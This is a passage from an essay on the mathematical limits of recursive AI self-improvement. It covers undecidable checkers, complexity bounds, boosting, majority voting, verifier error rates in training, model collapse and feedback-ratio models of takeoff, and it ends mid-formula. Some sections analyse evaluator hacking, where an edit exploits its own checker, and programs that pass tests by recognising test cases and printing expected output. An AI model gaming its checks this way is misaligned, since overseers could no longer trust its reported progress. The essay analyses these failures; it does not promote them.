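A self-improving program also has to check its edits, and Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can do this correctly for every program. Suppose a checker could always tell whether an edited program would eventually solve more problems than the original. Given a program B that does solve more, and any program Q, we could write an edited program that runs Q and, if Q stops, does what B does. This edited program would solve more problems than the original exactly when Q stops, so the checker could be used to tell whether any program stops, which no procedure can do.

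The edit is an improvement if Q stops, but it never solves anything if Q runs forever. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether Q stops, which no program can do for every Q.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) constructs an edit that a given checker misjudges. By Kleene's recursion theorem, the edit can run the checker on the edit's own text. It then behaves badly if the checker accepts it and well if the checker rejects it, so either verdict is wrong, for much the same reason that Legg's predictor is always wrong about the sequence built from its own guesses. The paper treats this as a formal counterpart of evaluator hacking, in which a program exploits the procedure that judges it.

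The paper also proves that no searcher can always find a good edit when a generator's list contains one, even if the searcher can read the generator's code. This task seems easier than judging every edit, but the generator can propose an edit whose behaviour depends on what the searcher decides.

These theorems show that every checker fails somewhere, but not that it fails often or on the edits it is likely to check. Mahoney pointed out in 2008 that people can prove whether many programs halt, even though no method works for all programs. Yampolskiy lists Rice's theorem among the obstacles to self-improvement, but he accepts that programs designed for a specific purpose avoid it. A checker can also decline to give a verdict, as the Gödel machine in effect does when it doesn't make an edit because it has no proof.

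Time limits remove the obstacle posed by Rice's theorem. The program that edits its code every night has a deadline for each problem, so it can run the edited version to find out whether the edit raises its score. The theorem would apply if the question were whether the edited version would ever solve more problems, given unlimited time.

Majumdar goes further, arguing that no computable procedure can correctly certify general ability for every agent, so methods of recursive self-improvement that rely on certifying it internally are "ill-posed". But a program doesn't need to judge every possible successor correctly, because it can accept the few whose ability it can establish and reject the rest. His proof also applies Rice's theorem to agents with fixed limits on computing and time, whereas the theorem is about all programs, including those that never stop. If there are finitely many tasks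 and each one ends after a fixed number of steps, a certifier can simulate the agent on all of them and calculate its score.

Undecidability also depends on unlimited memory. *Alan Turing's results are profound, but not relevant here* (Powell, 2009) summarises a proof that people could in principle detect every endless computation on a computer with finite memory. A machine with *b* bits of memory in total has at most 2^*b* possible states. If it runs for more than 2^*b* steps without new input, it must have repeated a state, so it will loop forever. With only 1,000 bits there are already more than 10^301 possible states, so this method takes too much computation to be useful in practice.

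### Can a program produce something more complex than itself?

Another objection is that a program can't output a program more complex than itself. Yampolskiy takes this from a list of arguments against self-improvement that Mahoney posted in 2008. De Blanc's machine with the rising model number shows that the claim isn't exactly true. In McCabe's correct version, the complexity of an output is at most that of the program plus that of its input, plus a small constant.

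This would limit self-improvement only if better programs had to be more complex. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes a Twitter user who argues that they must be. The user defines intelligence as the ability to predict the world, infers that a more intelligent program must contain more of the world's complexity, and concludes that no program can produce a more intelligent one.

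The inference fails because a program can be complex without being good. A commenter imagines a program that predicts a ball's path on the Moon by drawing straight lines between a hundred stored measurements. A better program stores only the ball's initial position and velocity and the strength of gravity, and calculates a parabola from them. Another program might be complex because it contains several megabytes of false data. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) notes that a successor can be less complex than its predecessor if it compresses information that was spread across several structures.

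The Twitter user's argument works better if the first program is already the simplest one with its level of ability. Any program that reaches a higher level must then be at least as complex, because it can also do what the first program does, and no simpler program can. But a first program written by people would almost certainly be more complex than necessary.

A billion PCs can do far more work than one, but McCabe adds that they are probably not much more complex, since a description of one PC and an instruction to make a billion copies describe them all.

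### Mahoney's logarithmic bound

Mahoney also tried to define recursive self-improvement precisely. In Yampolskiy's account, a goal is a rule that gives each output a score. A program has the goal if more running time never lowers its score and always raises it eventually. Roughly, one program improves on another if both have the goal and the first scores higher at some time limit and never scores lower at a longer one. A program *P*₁ is recursively self-improving if it can print *P*₂, *P*₂ can print *P*₃, and so on forever, with each program improving on the one before.

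Very simple programs fit this definition. Suppose the goal is to print a large number, and each program gets *t* steps. If *P*₁ prints *t* + 1, *P*₂ prints *t* + 2 and so on, each program is better than the one before it and can print the next program by changing one number. In his exchange with Denis, Mahoney conceded that his definitions do not distinguish recursive self-improvement from an ordinary program with a goal.

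He then proved that the complexity of the *n*th program in such a chain grows no faster than log *n*. A description of the *n*th program needs only the first program and the number of times to run the step that prints a successor. The first program has a fixed length, and the number takes about log₂ *n* bits, plus a few to mark where it ends. A million rewrites add about 20 bits, and a billion about 30. De Blanc's machine gains complexity about as fast as this bound allows, because its model number counts the rewrites.

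Yampolskiy infers that such a program could gain very little knowledge in practice. But the bound also applies to programs that clearly improve. A commenter under *Contra Anton* compares two versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns games by playing against itself. One has played a single game of Go and the other 10^20. Apart from about four characters that set the number of games, the same source code produces both, so their complexity is almost the same. Yet only the second can play well straight away. Its skill was implicit in the original code, but someone who wanted a strong opponent would still have had to wait for the games to finish.

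Mahoney's bound and Legg's theorem together give a necessary minimum for one kind of self-improvement. Suppose a program repeatedly rewrites itself without outside input, and the final version must be able to learn to predict every sequence of complexity up to *n*. By Legg's theorem, the final version must have a complexity of about *n*. The rewrites can add only about the logarithm of their number, so the seed program must supply almost all of that complexity. Unless the unknown constants are large, a seed program with a complexity of 1,000 bits can't reach *n* = 2,000 even in a billion rewrites. The minimum is high only because the predictor has to learn sequences that are practically impossible to compute. Legg's short predictor can learn the others, given unlimited time.

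### Yampolskiy's proof by contradiction

Yampolskiy's own argument, that a program can't modify itself to solve a problem it couldn't solve before, doesn't depend on complexity. The argument fails when there is a deadline, as we saw with the delay-removing program. It is correct if time is unlimited, but by that standard a program that lists all possible proofs from a set of axioms is already as good at proving theorems from those axioms as any mathematician will ever be.

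Mahoney's list contains an informal version, that an agent able to reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent. But for some problems, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Five days later, Mahoney suggested using such problems as tests, including factoring the product of two random 1,000-digit primes. A program can check the factors with a single multiplication, so it can recognise a successor that is better at factoring than it is.

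Mahoney was not satisfied with this, because nobody has proved that such problems are hard. People believe they are only because many have tried and failed to solve them. He also thought that choosing a set of hard problems takes as much intelligence as solving them. These are good reasons to doubt that factoring measures intelligence in general, but a program can still detect that its successor solved a problem it failed to solve in the same time.

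The argument is strongest when the program lacks a fact about the world. If someone tosses a coin in another room, the program can't work out how it landed. A successor can't either, however well the program designs it, unless it gets new information, such as from a camera in the room.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes a related point with the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If a program computes new data from old data alone, the new data can't contain more information about the world than the old data. A language model that trains only on its own outputs therefore can't learn new facts about the world from them. According to the paper, a self-improving system needs a process that proposes changes and judges them by something other than how well they reproduce the system's current outputs.

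That process doesn't have to supply new facts. A proof checker's verdict already follows from the axioms and the proof, but the checker can pick out the one correct proof among a thousand attempts. A program that learns from that proof may find the next one sooner.

Few practical systems are closed. The survey by Chen and colleagues finds that almost every new system that critiques and revises its own answers relies on an external signal, such as the result of running code or a retrieved document. If the program already has the code, running it adds no information in Kolmogorov's sense, because the result follows from the code, though it may save the program a lot of reasoning. A retrieved document of one megabyte can add up to eight million bits, compared with about 20 from a million rewrites without any input.

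## Learning theorems that give an exact minimum

Some theorems in learning theory give a definite minimum, such as 50% accuracy, whereas Legg's bound has an unknown constant and concerns sequences that no real computer could print. A learner slightly above the minimum can reach almost any accuracy, but one below it can't. These theorems can be exact because each defines the task, the procedure and success in advance. They apply to a real system only if their premises hold.

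### Boosting a weak learner

Boosting is a way to combine many weak rules into an accurate one. *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) introduces it with the example of a gambler who asks an expert how to pick winning horses. The expert can't state a general strategy but, when shown the results of particular races, offers a rule of thumb such as "bet on the favourite". Each rule is only slightly better than guessing.

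Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, had already proved that such a combination is possible for yes-or-no questions. His method trains the same weak learner three times:

1. The learner finds a rule for the original examples.
2. It finds another rule for a set in which the first rule is right on exactly half the examples.
3. It finds a last rule for the examples on which the first two disagree.
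4. The three rules decide new cases by majority vote.

If each rule is wrong on at most a share *a* of its own set, the vote is wrong on at most 3*a*² − 2*a*³ of the original examples. An error of 45% becomes 42.5%. Applying the method repeatedly to its own results brings that error below 0.1% after eight levels, using up to 6,561 rules, but leaves an error of 50% unchanged.

The same formula gives the error of three voters who make mistakes independently. The second and third sets make the later rules less likely to repeat the earlier ones' mistakes, so the vote does at least as well as if the mistakes were independent.

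Freund and Schapire's version works in *T* rounds. After each round, it puts more weight on the examples that the latest rule got wrong, then asks the learner for another rule. The final decision is a vote in which more accurate rules count for more. If every rule is right on a share ½ + *γ* of the weighted examples, the final error on the training examples is at most

exp(−2*γ*²*T*).

If the rules are right 55% of the time, *γ* is 0.05, and 1,000 rounds guarantee an error of at most about 0.7%. The same guarantee takes 25,000 rounds if the rules are right 51% of the time.

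The threshold applies to *γ*, which must be above zero. This is also necessary for the vote to get every training example right. Such a vote puts more than half its weight on the right answer for each example, so however the examples are weighted, at least one of the rules must be right on more than half of them by weight.

Most of the difficulty comes from requiring the learner to beat chance on every reweighting of the data. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 emails are easy to classify and 4,000 are hard, and a learner's rules all get the easy ones right and the hard ones wrong. The learner scores 60%, well above chance. But once the hard emails carry half the weight, its rules score 50%, and boosting stops helping. Schapire cites a proof by Kearns and Valiant that this can happen with a whole class of problems. If all inputs are equally likely, a learner can do slightly better than chance on monotone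 functions (where changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0), but no efficient learner can reach high accuracy.

Nobody can test every reweighting, but boosting uses only *T* of them and measures the learner's accuracy on each as it runs. Freund and Schapire's general bound uses these measured values, so *γ* doesn't need to be known in advance. Boosting still needs the correct answer for every training example, and a separate set of examples to measure how well the result works on new cases.

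### Majority voting

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved a similar result about juries. If voters are independent and each is right with probability above ½, the majority of a large enough group is almost certainly right, and if the probability is below ½, the majority is almost certainly wrong. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 84% of the time when each voter is right 55% of the time, and about 16% of the time when each is right 45% of the time. The error bound is the same as for boosting, with the number of voters in place of *T*.

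The premise that may fail here is independence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested it with nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The panel reached 72.0%, and its best member reached 71.8% alone. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independence predicts fewer than one such item.

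To check the premise, one can measure how strongly the judges' errors correlate on questions with known answers. If the average correlation is *φ*, then *n* judges are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*φ*)

independent votes. Kohli's judges had a correlation of 0.391, so nine of them were worth 2.2 votes. By the same formula, 101 such judges would be worth 2.5. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) likewise finds that shared errors leave some error in the vote however large the committee.

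If one model answers the same question repeatedly, using fresh random numbers each time, its answers to that question are independent. But the threshold then applies to each question separately. If a model always gets the same 55% of questions right and the rest wrong, its average accuracy is 55%, and voting over 101 answers to each question doesn't raise it.

### Training on the majority answer

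In test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers each question many times, treats the most common answer as correct, and trains itself to give that answer more often. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out when this goes wrong on questions with two possible answers. With 65 answers, the majority is wrong at most 0.6% of the time if a single answer is right 70% of the time, but at least 99.4% of the time if a single answer is right only 30% of the time.

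More votes therefore identify the model's most likely answer more reliably, but they can't correct that answer if it's wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that the model generally can't detect the error without outside information, because a decisive majority looks the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the majority answer raises the probability of the model's initially most likely answer to 1, even if that answer is wrong. For example, suppose a model gets one question right 60% of the time. On another, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. After enough training, it always gets the first question right and the second wrong, so its average accuracy rises from 45% to 50%. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions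 whose majority answer is wrong rises sharply with difficulty.

On questions with many possible answers, the right one only has to be more common than any other. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) proves a threshold for how much agreement is enough. If no single wrong answer makes up more than 1/*L* of the model's wrong answers, then any answer that makes up more than 1/*L* of all its answers must be right. For example, if the errors divide evenly among three wrong answers, agreement above one third is enough. If the model always makes the same mistake, *L* is 1 and no level of agreement is enough.

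Measuring *L* requires knowing the right answers. Khanbayov and Kurban used charts that a program had drawn from known data, with each set of data drawn in eight styles. On questions where the most common answer was wrong, the median *L* was between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model. At those values, agreement would have to exceed a threshold between 67% and 75%. One could then apply the threshold to charts with unknown answers, if the errors there are as varied. But training on the consensus can undermine this assumption by making errors less varied. When Khanbayov and Kurban trained a model this way, its accuracy fell in all five runs.

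### Verifiers that make mistakes

The majority vote isn't the only unreliable verifier. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse a common training method in which a model answers a problem several times and the verifier accepts or rejects each answer. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Let

*J* = (share of right answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted).

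If *p* is the probability that the model's answer is wrong, then on average *p* changes at the rate

−*η* (*J*/*σ*) *p*²(1 − *p*)²,

where *η* is the learning rate and *σ* measures how much the rewards vary. Everything except *J* is positive whenever *p* is strictly between 0 and 1, so the sign of *J* decides the outcome. Above zero, the model improves until it is almost always right. Below zero, it gets worse until it is almost always wrong. At exactly zero, it only drifts at random.

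The verifier's accuracy is a poor guide to *J*. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are right, and the verifier accepts 0.5% of the right answers and 1% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are correct 89% of the time, mostly because it rejects wrong answers, but *J* is negative and training makes the model worse. Another verifier accepts every right answer and 90% of the wrong ones. Only 19% of its verdicts are correct, but *J* is 0.1 and the model improves.

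The majority vote is a special case. With two possible answers, if the majority is right, the vote accepts all the right answers and none of the wrong ones, so *J* is 1. If the majority is wrong, the reverse happens and *J* is −1.

Rad and colleagues' theorem also requires the model to produce a right answer at least sometimes, since training can't strengthen one that never appears. This minimum is very low, but the starting rate greatly affects how much training the model needs in practice. If the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, a model that starts with one right answer in 1,000 needs roughly ten times as much training to reach 50% right answers as one that starts with one in 100.

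To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained a small language model to write Python programs and deliberately corrupted its rewards. Accuracy on new problems rose when *J* was above zero and fell when *J* was below zero. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the peak score was 0.892 when the verifier misjudged 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, 0.851 when both error rates were 40%, and 0.781 when both were 50%, where *J* is zero. That last score was the lowest of the 25 settings, most of which were run only once.

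Rad and colleagues conclude that the verifier's errors slow learning but don't change its final result, as long as *J* stays positive. The delay can be large, though. Late in training, reducing the model's errors by another factor of 100 multiplies the total training time by about 10 with a perfect verifier, but by about 100 with one that rejects some right answers.

The most doubtful premise is that the verifier is equally likely to accept every kind of wrong answer. Suppose it accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of ordinary wrong ones, but always accepts programs that recognise the test cases and print the expected output. While such programs are rare, *J* is about 0.8. But they pass more often than correct programs do, so training will eventually favour them.

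*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found a milder form of this problem in real test suites. *J* was well above zero, and wrong answers didn't take over. But of the reward given to answers the tests should have rejected, nearly half went to answers with real bugs, concentrated in tasks identifiable in advance. To check the premise, researchers would need to mark a sample of answers independently and calculate how often the tests accept each kind of mistake. They would have to repeat this during training, because the mistakes change as the model does.

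### Judging better than one answers

Without an outside verifier, a model can judge its own answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines a positive generation-verification gap as the case in which choosing among several of the model's answers gives the right one more often than a single attempt does. The condition *J* > 0 is closely related. If a share *a* of the answers is right, and the model accepts a share *r* of the right ones and *w* of the wrong ones, then the share of accepted answers that are right is

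*ar* / (*ar* + (1 − *a*)*w*).

The share of accepted answers that are right is greater than *a* exactly when *r* is greater than *w*. For example, if the model is right 30% of the time and accepts 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, about 46% of the answers it accepts are right.

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, model how this gap changes during training. They measure the language model's uncertainty about a single answer and about the answer it judges best of several, and treat lower uncertainty as greater ability. Training reduces both values at rates that depend on the gap between them. If the values start at 1.0 and 0.8, and the first falls twice as fast as the second, they meet at 0.6, where the gap is gone and improvement stops. In this model, uncertainty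 approaches its limit exponentially, and a larger initial gap gives a larger total gain.

The threshold here is a gap of zero, or a fitted value near it. But Sun and colleagues assume that answering improves faster than judging. If both improved at the same rate, the gap would never close, and the equations would predict endless improvement. Sun and colleagues fitted the equations to training runs rather than deriving them from the workings of a neural network, which they consider intractable for now.

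Uncertainty is also a risky measure of ability because a model can become more certain of a wrong answer, as the majority-vote results show. A better check would measure the model's accuracy at both answering and judging, on questions with known answers, at several points in training to see which improves faster.

### Retraining on generated data

A model can also train on everything it generates, without any judge. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, by Hector Zenil and colleagues, argues that this gives the model no direction in which to improve. A successor trained to imitate its predecessor's outputs can at best copy them exactly.

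With a limited sample, the copy also loses variety. Suppose each generation draws 1,000 samples from the last and reproduces their frequencies. An outcome with probability 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing, and if it doesn't appear, it can never return. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity by the probability that two random samples differ. In this example, this probability falls by 0.1% per generation on average, and eventually only one outcome is left.

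Real data can prevent this. In a simplified version without sampling errors, each generation mixes a share of the real distribution into the model's current one. The distance from the real distribution shrinks to zero if the shares sum to infinity over all generations, even if the shares themselves shrink toward zero. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on leave only 1% of the original error after 99 generations, while shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on never reduce it below half. When samples are limited, the number of samples must also grow faster than the share of real data shrinks.

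These conditions work from any starting point because the model reproduces the mixture perfectly apart from sampling error. Real training is less exact, so the starting model matters too. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Bertrand and colleagues (2024) on mixing real and generated data. The stability theorem in that work requires a first model that is already close to the real distribution and a large enough share of real data in each round. One can test the first model on held-out real data and record the source of each later example. It is harder to establish how close the model must be and how large the share must be, because both depend on properties of the network's training that are difficult to measure.

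Outside information can also come from a verifier that filters the generated data. Yi and colleagues study this in linear regression, where a model estimates the coefficients of a linear formula from noisy data. The verifier accepts examples close enough to its own estimate. Yi and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to the verifier's estimate, and that a stricter verifier changes only how fast this happens.

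Suppose the true slope of a line is 2.0 and the verifier's estimate is 2.2. A model that starts with an estimate of 3.0 will improve a great deal. One that starts at 2.1 will end up with twice its original error. One that starts at 1.5 will improve until it reaches about 2.0, then get worse as it continues to 2.2. A lasting gain therefore requires the verifier's estimate to be closer to the truth than the model's.

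This is compatible with Rad and colleagues' result that a verifier only slightly better than chance is enough for near-perfect accuracy, because the two theorems assume different kinds of mistake. Rad and colleagues assume random mistakes, which average out over many answers, while Yi and colleagues assume a consistent bias, which the model learns. Finding out which kind of mistake a real verifier makes requires independent evidence of the truth. A high acceptance rate isn't enough, because the rate also rises as the model learns the verifier's bias.

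### A ceiling on capacity

The results so far set lower limits on the learner or its verifier. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, prove an upper limit. They consider programs that can change the set of rules they are able to learn, and measure that set's capacity by its VC dimension, the size of the largest group of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For example, rules that answer "yes" only for numbers above some cut-off can give a single number either label, but they can't label the smaller of two numbers "yes" and the larger "no", so their VC dimension is 1.

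Wang, Dorchen and Jin call a range of rules learnable if, for any accuracy short of perfection, some fixed number of examples is very likely to be enough, wherever the examples come from. That number grows with the range's VC dimension. They conclude that a self-modifying program stays able to learn in this sense if and only if the VC dimension of everything it might become has a finite limit.

A program could lose the guarantee that its rules work on new data by making edits that look like improvements. A formula with enough terms can fit any set of data, like the one that fit 2, 4, 6, 8 and then gave 58. A program that rewards itself for fitting its current data, with even a small bonus for extra capacity, could keep expanding until the guarantee no longer holds.

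As a safeguard, Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose accepting an edit only if it keeps capacity below a cap and reduces the error on separate test data by a sufficient margin. With high probability, every accepted edit then reduces the true error by at least a chosen amount *τ*. Since the error can't fall below zero, this limits how many edits the program can accept. If *τ* is one percentage point, the limit is 100.

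The cap has to cover all possible versions together, because a program that held one fixed rule at a time would have a VC dimension of zero in every version but could still adopt every possible rule in turn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin deal with this by fixing a limited family of rules in advance.

The VC dimension of the programs a real computer can hold is always finite. A computer with *b* bits of memory can hold at most 2^*b* different programs, so their VC dimension is at most *b*. But for a computer with a terabyte of memory, this limit is about eight trillion, far too high to give a useful guarantee with ordinary amounts of data. For a neural network, one can calculate a tighter limit from the number of parameters.

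The most important premise is that the guarantee must hold for every possible source of data. Large neural networks often do well on new data even when they have enough capacity to memorise their training examples. A learner that exceeds the ceiling therefore loses the worst-case guarantee but may still learn.

### Why passing a minimum does not imply compounding

Each of these numbers applies to a particular task. A verifier might have a *J* of 0.8 on short programs with thorough tests but a negative *J* on research proposals, if it scores confident writing higher than sound ideas. A model that clears the threshold on programs may therefore still be unable to learn to write better proposals.

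These minimums also apply to a single loop, in which the part that produces improvements is fixed or follows an assumed rule. In boosting, the same weak learner produces every rule. The final vote is much more accurate than the individual rules, but boosting doesn't use it to build a better learner. Rad and colleagues' equation takes the verifier as given, and improvement slows to zero as the model's errors on the problem disappear.

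For improvement to compound, the gain from one loop must make the next loop more productive. If boosting somehow produced a learner with a *γ* of 0.06 instead of 0.05, the next problem would need 694 rounds instead of 1,000 for the same guarantee. Similarly, a model that learned to write better programs might also write better tests, which would raise *J* on harder problems. But *γ* and *J* are inputs to these theorems, which don't determine how much training on one problem changes them for the next. The feedback ratio measures this effect and can stay below 1 even if the program exceeds the minimum in every loop.

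## When improvements compound, and how that is measured

Every argument that self-improvement will compound needs a premise about how much further improvement each gain in ability brings. Chalmers argues by induction, from one generation of machines to the next. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. If it is also 10% better at designing machines, as his proportionality thesis implies, it can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and the successor can do the same. After 25 generations, the machines would be more than ten times as intelligent as people.

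The thesis combines a machine's design ability with the difficulty of finding the next improvement, and these can change separately. A new machine may design better than its predecessor, but the next improvement may also be harder to find.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats the premise as a question in economics. The "return on cognitive reinvestment" is the further ability a program gains by using its cognitive work to improve its own cognition. Yudkowsky looked to human evolution, the history of computing and other sources for evidence of how large these returns are, but he had no formula for deriving a threshold from that evidence.

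### The feedback ratio

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives such a formula. His model covers a whole research operation, which may include people as well as AI systems. Its capability *x* is the average fall in the cost of completing a fixed set of research tasks to a fixed standard, on a logarithmic scale. When *x* rises by 1, the tasks become about 2.7 times cheaper. Three quantities determine whether a gain in *x* leads to larger gains later:

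- the recursive gain *a*: how much an increase in capability would speed up later research if the research process could use all of it;
- the surviving fraction *χ*: the share of that gain that gets through the development process and into a successor;
- the hardening *σ*: how much the same increase in capability slows later research, because the remaining problems are harder.

Suppose *a* is 2 and *χ* is 0.5, so the realised gain *χa* is 1. If *x* rises by 0.01, later research goes about 1% faster. If *σ* is 0.8, harder problems slow it by about 0.8%, so it still comes out ahead. The feedback ratio is

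*R* = *χa*/*σ*,

which here is 1.25. *χ* can be low even for a very capable system. For example, AI agents might propose a thousand good experiments a week at a laboratory that has the computers to run only ten.

To see why the threshold is 1, imagine two copies of the same research operation, one with a small head start *ξ* in capability. Let *v* be the current speed of progress and *τ* the delay before a gain in capability starts to speed up research. The head start changes at the rate

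*vχa* × *ξ*(*t* − *τ*) − *vσ* × *ξ*(*t*).

The first term is the extra progress the leader makes because it was more capable *τ* years ago. The second is the progress it loses because it has already reached harder problems. Without a delay, the two terms combine into *vσ*(*R* − 1)*ξ*. The head start therefore grows exponentially if *R* is above 1 and shrinks if *R* is below 1.

The delay changes how fast this happens but leaves the threshold where it was. A head start that grows at a steady rate *λ* has to satisfy

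*λ* + *vσ* = *vχa* × e^(−*λτ*).

At *λ* = 0, the left side is *vσ* and the right side is *vχa*. If *R* is above 1, the right side is larger. As *λ* increases, the left side rises and the right side falls, so they are equal at some positive growth rate. If *R* is below 1, the left side is larger at zero, so no positive growth rate satisfies the equation. A similar comparison rules out growing oscillations.

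The speed *v* multiplies both terms, so a laboratory that doubles its staff may progress faster without changing *R*. Extra computing power changes *R* if it raises *χ* by letting more of the AI's proposals through.

Now suppose the realised gain stays at 3 and progress gets harder as *x* approaches a limit of 1, with *σ* = 2/(1 − *x*). Then

*R* = 3(1 − *x*)/2.

The ratio is 1.5 at *x* = 0, exactly 1 at *x* = 1/3, and 0.6 at *x* = 0.6. Improvements compound for the least capable of these three systems and fade for the most capable one. People usually expect the reverse, with improvements compounding only above a minimum level of intelligence.

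The delay also limits how fast improvements can compound. If the loop takes half a year and *R* is 1.5, each pass multiplies the effect of an improvement by at most 1.5. Two passes a year multiply it by at most 2.25, which is a continuous growth rate of (ln 1.5)/0.5, or about 0.81 a year. Adding researchers can't push the rate past that unless it shortens the loop or raises *R*.

Burtsev's own simulations let the surviving fraction start at a half and rise with capability. He chose the baseline so that *x* reaches 0.5 after 24 years without any feedback, in line with surveys in which experts put human-level AI around 2050. The simulations differ only in *a*:

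| Recursive gain *a* | Highest *R* | Years to *x* = 0.5 | Years to *x* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 |

With *a* = 3, the ratio starts at 0.75, passes 1 at about *x* = 0.11 and falls below it again at about *x* = 0.30. The short period above 1 barely looks like a takeoff, but its gains remain. Feedback also saves decades when *a* is 0.5, although the ratio never comes close to 1. The years depend entirely on the assumed values, and Burtsev says most of these values have no direct estimates.

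### Is there a critical level of capability?

Burtsev concludes that the crossing "need not occur at any particular level of model capability". In the worked example, the system at *x* = 0.6 has a ratio of 0.6. If someone discovers a new type of architecture that raises the limit from 1 to 2, *σ* falls from 5 to about 1.4 and the ratio rises to 2.1, even though the system's capability hasn't changed.

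The ratio can also exceed 1 for a group of laboratories even when it is below 1 within each one. Suppose each unit of improvement at one of two laboratories produces 0.7 units of further improvement there and 0.4 units at the other, through published papers or shared software. If both start with one extra unit, each gets 1.1 units in the next round. Neither laboratory could detect this growth from its internal ratio of 0.7.

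Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, do include a critical level. In their first theorem, they assume that once capability *I* reaches some level *I*₁, it grows at a rate of at least *a*₀*I*^*p*, where *p* is above 1 and *a*₀ is a growth constant unrelated to Burtsev's *a*. They prove that capability then becomes infinite in a finite time. For example, let *p* be 2, *a*₀ be 0.1 a year and the critical level be 2. Capability takes at most 2.5 years to go from 2 to 4, 1.25 years to go from 4 to 8, and so on, so it passes every finite level within five years of reaching the critical level.

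The theorem is also meant to cover programs that start below the critical level, but nothing in its premises makes such a program reach that level. The formula for their case is also wrong, since it puts the blow-up at no more than minus five years for a program that starts at 1. The argument works for programs already at the critical level, so that level is sufficient if the growth assumption is true. The theorem assumes that such a level exists.

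The two models can be reconciled. If the architecture, the computers and the research process all stay fixed, capability may be the only thing that changes, and a critical level can exist. That level changes if any of the other conditions change. Burtsev's example has a critical level at *x* = 1/3, though improvements stop compounding above it.

### How long the loop takes

Jafari and colleagues' blow-up also depends on treating improvement as continuous. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that real improvement comes in steps, because somebody has to design, train and test each new system before it can contribute to the next one. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the "generation time".

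Suppose no trip can take less than a day. Then only finitely many trips fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite in a finite time. That is true even if the gain on each trip is enormous. Ord proves that a blow-up, which he calls a singularity, happens if and only if two conditions hold:

- the generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many trips;
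- the gains from those trips add up to infinity.

Both conditions must hold. If the generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum is infinite and there is no singularity, however large the gains. If they shrink only slightly faster, as 1/*n*^1.01, their sum is finite, and gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on would be enough for a singularity.

Ord illustrates this with an old model by Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third half a year, and so on, so infinitely many doublings are complete after four years. But if a new generation of chips always takes at least three months to make, the doubling time falls to three months after 3.5 years and stays there. Speeds then rise sixteenfold every year, which is very fast but not a singularity.

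Ord expects a floor of this kind. Designing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades, designing better training takes months, and rewriting a scaffold can take seconds. The fastest of these improvement loops change only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so he thinks they would soon run out of improvements. Even without a singularity, progress could still be dangerous, because a tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

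His analysis also implies that blow-ups are hard to predict from data. Jafari and colleagues propose to estimate *p* from logs of recent progress. Ord replies, in effect, that no measurement over a finite period can confirm or rule out a singularity unless we already know the form of the equation. Growth can be slow in one range of capability and faster in another, and the minimum generation time may lie outside the range anyone has observed. He accepts such measurements as limited evidence.

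Whether improvements compound also depends on the scale used to measure capability. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly, but Elo is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so the odds have grown roughly exponentially. A small head start therefore grows over time when measured in odds but stays the same size in Elo, where the feedback ratio is exactly 1. Burtsev avoids this ambiguity by fixing the scale as the logarithm of cost, so anyone using a different index would have to convert their results before comparing them with his threshold.

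### Returns to software research

Economists describe the same balance with elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently derived a closely related condition using elasticities, also with a threshold of 1.

The economic model that Ord discusses shows the connection. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given computer. Research raises *A* at a rate proportional to

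(research labour)^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*).

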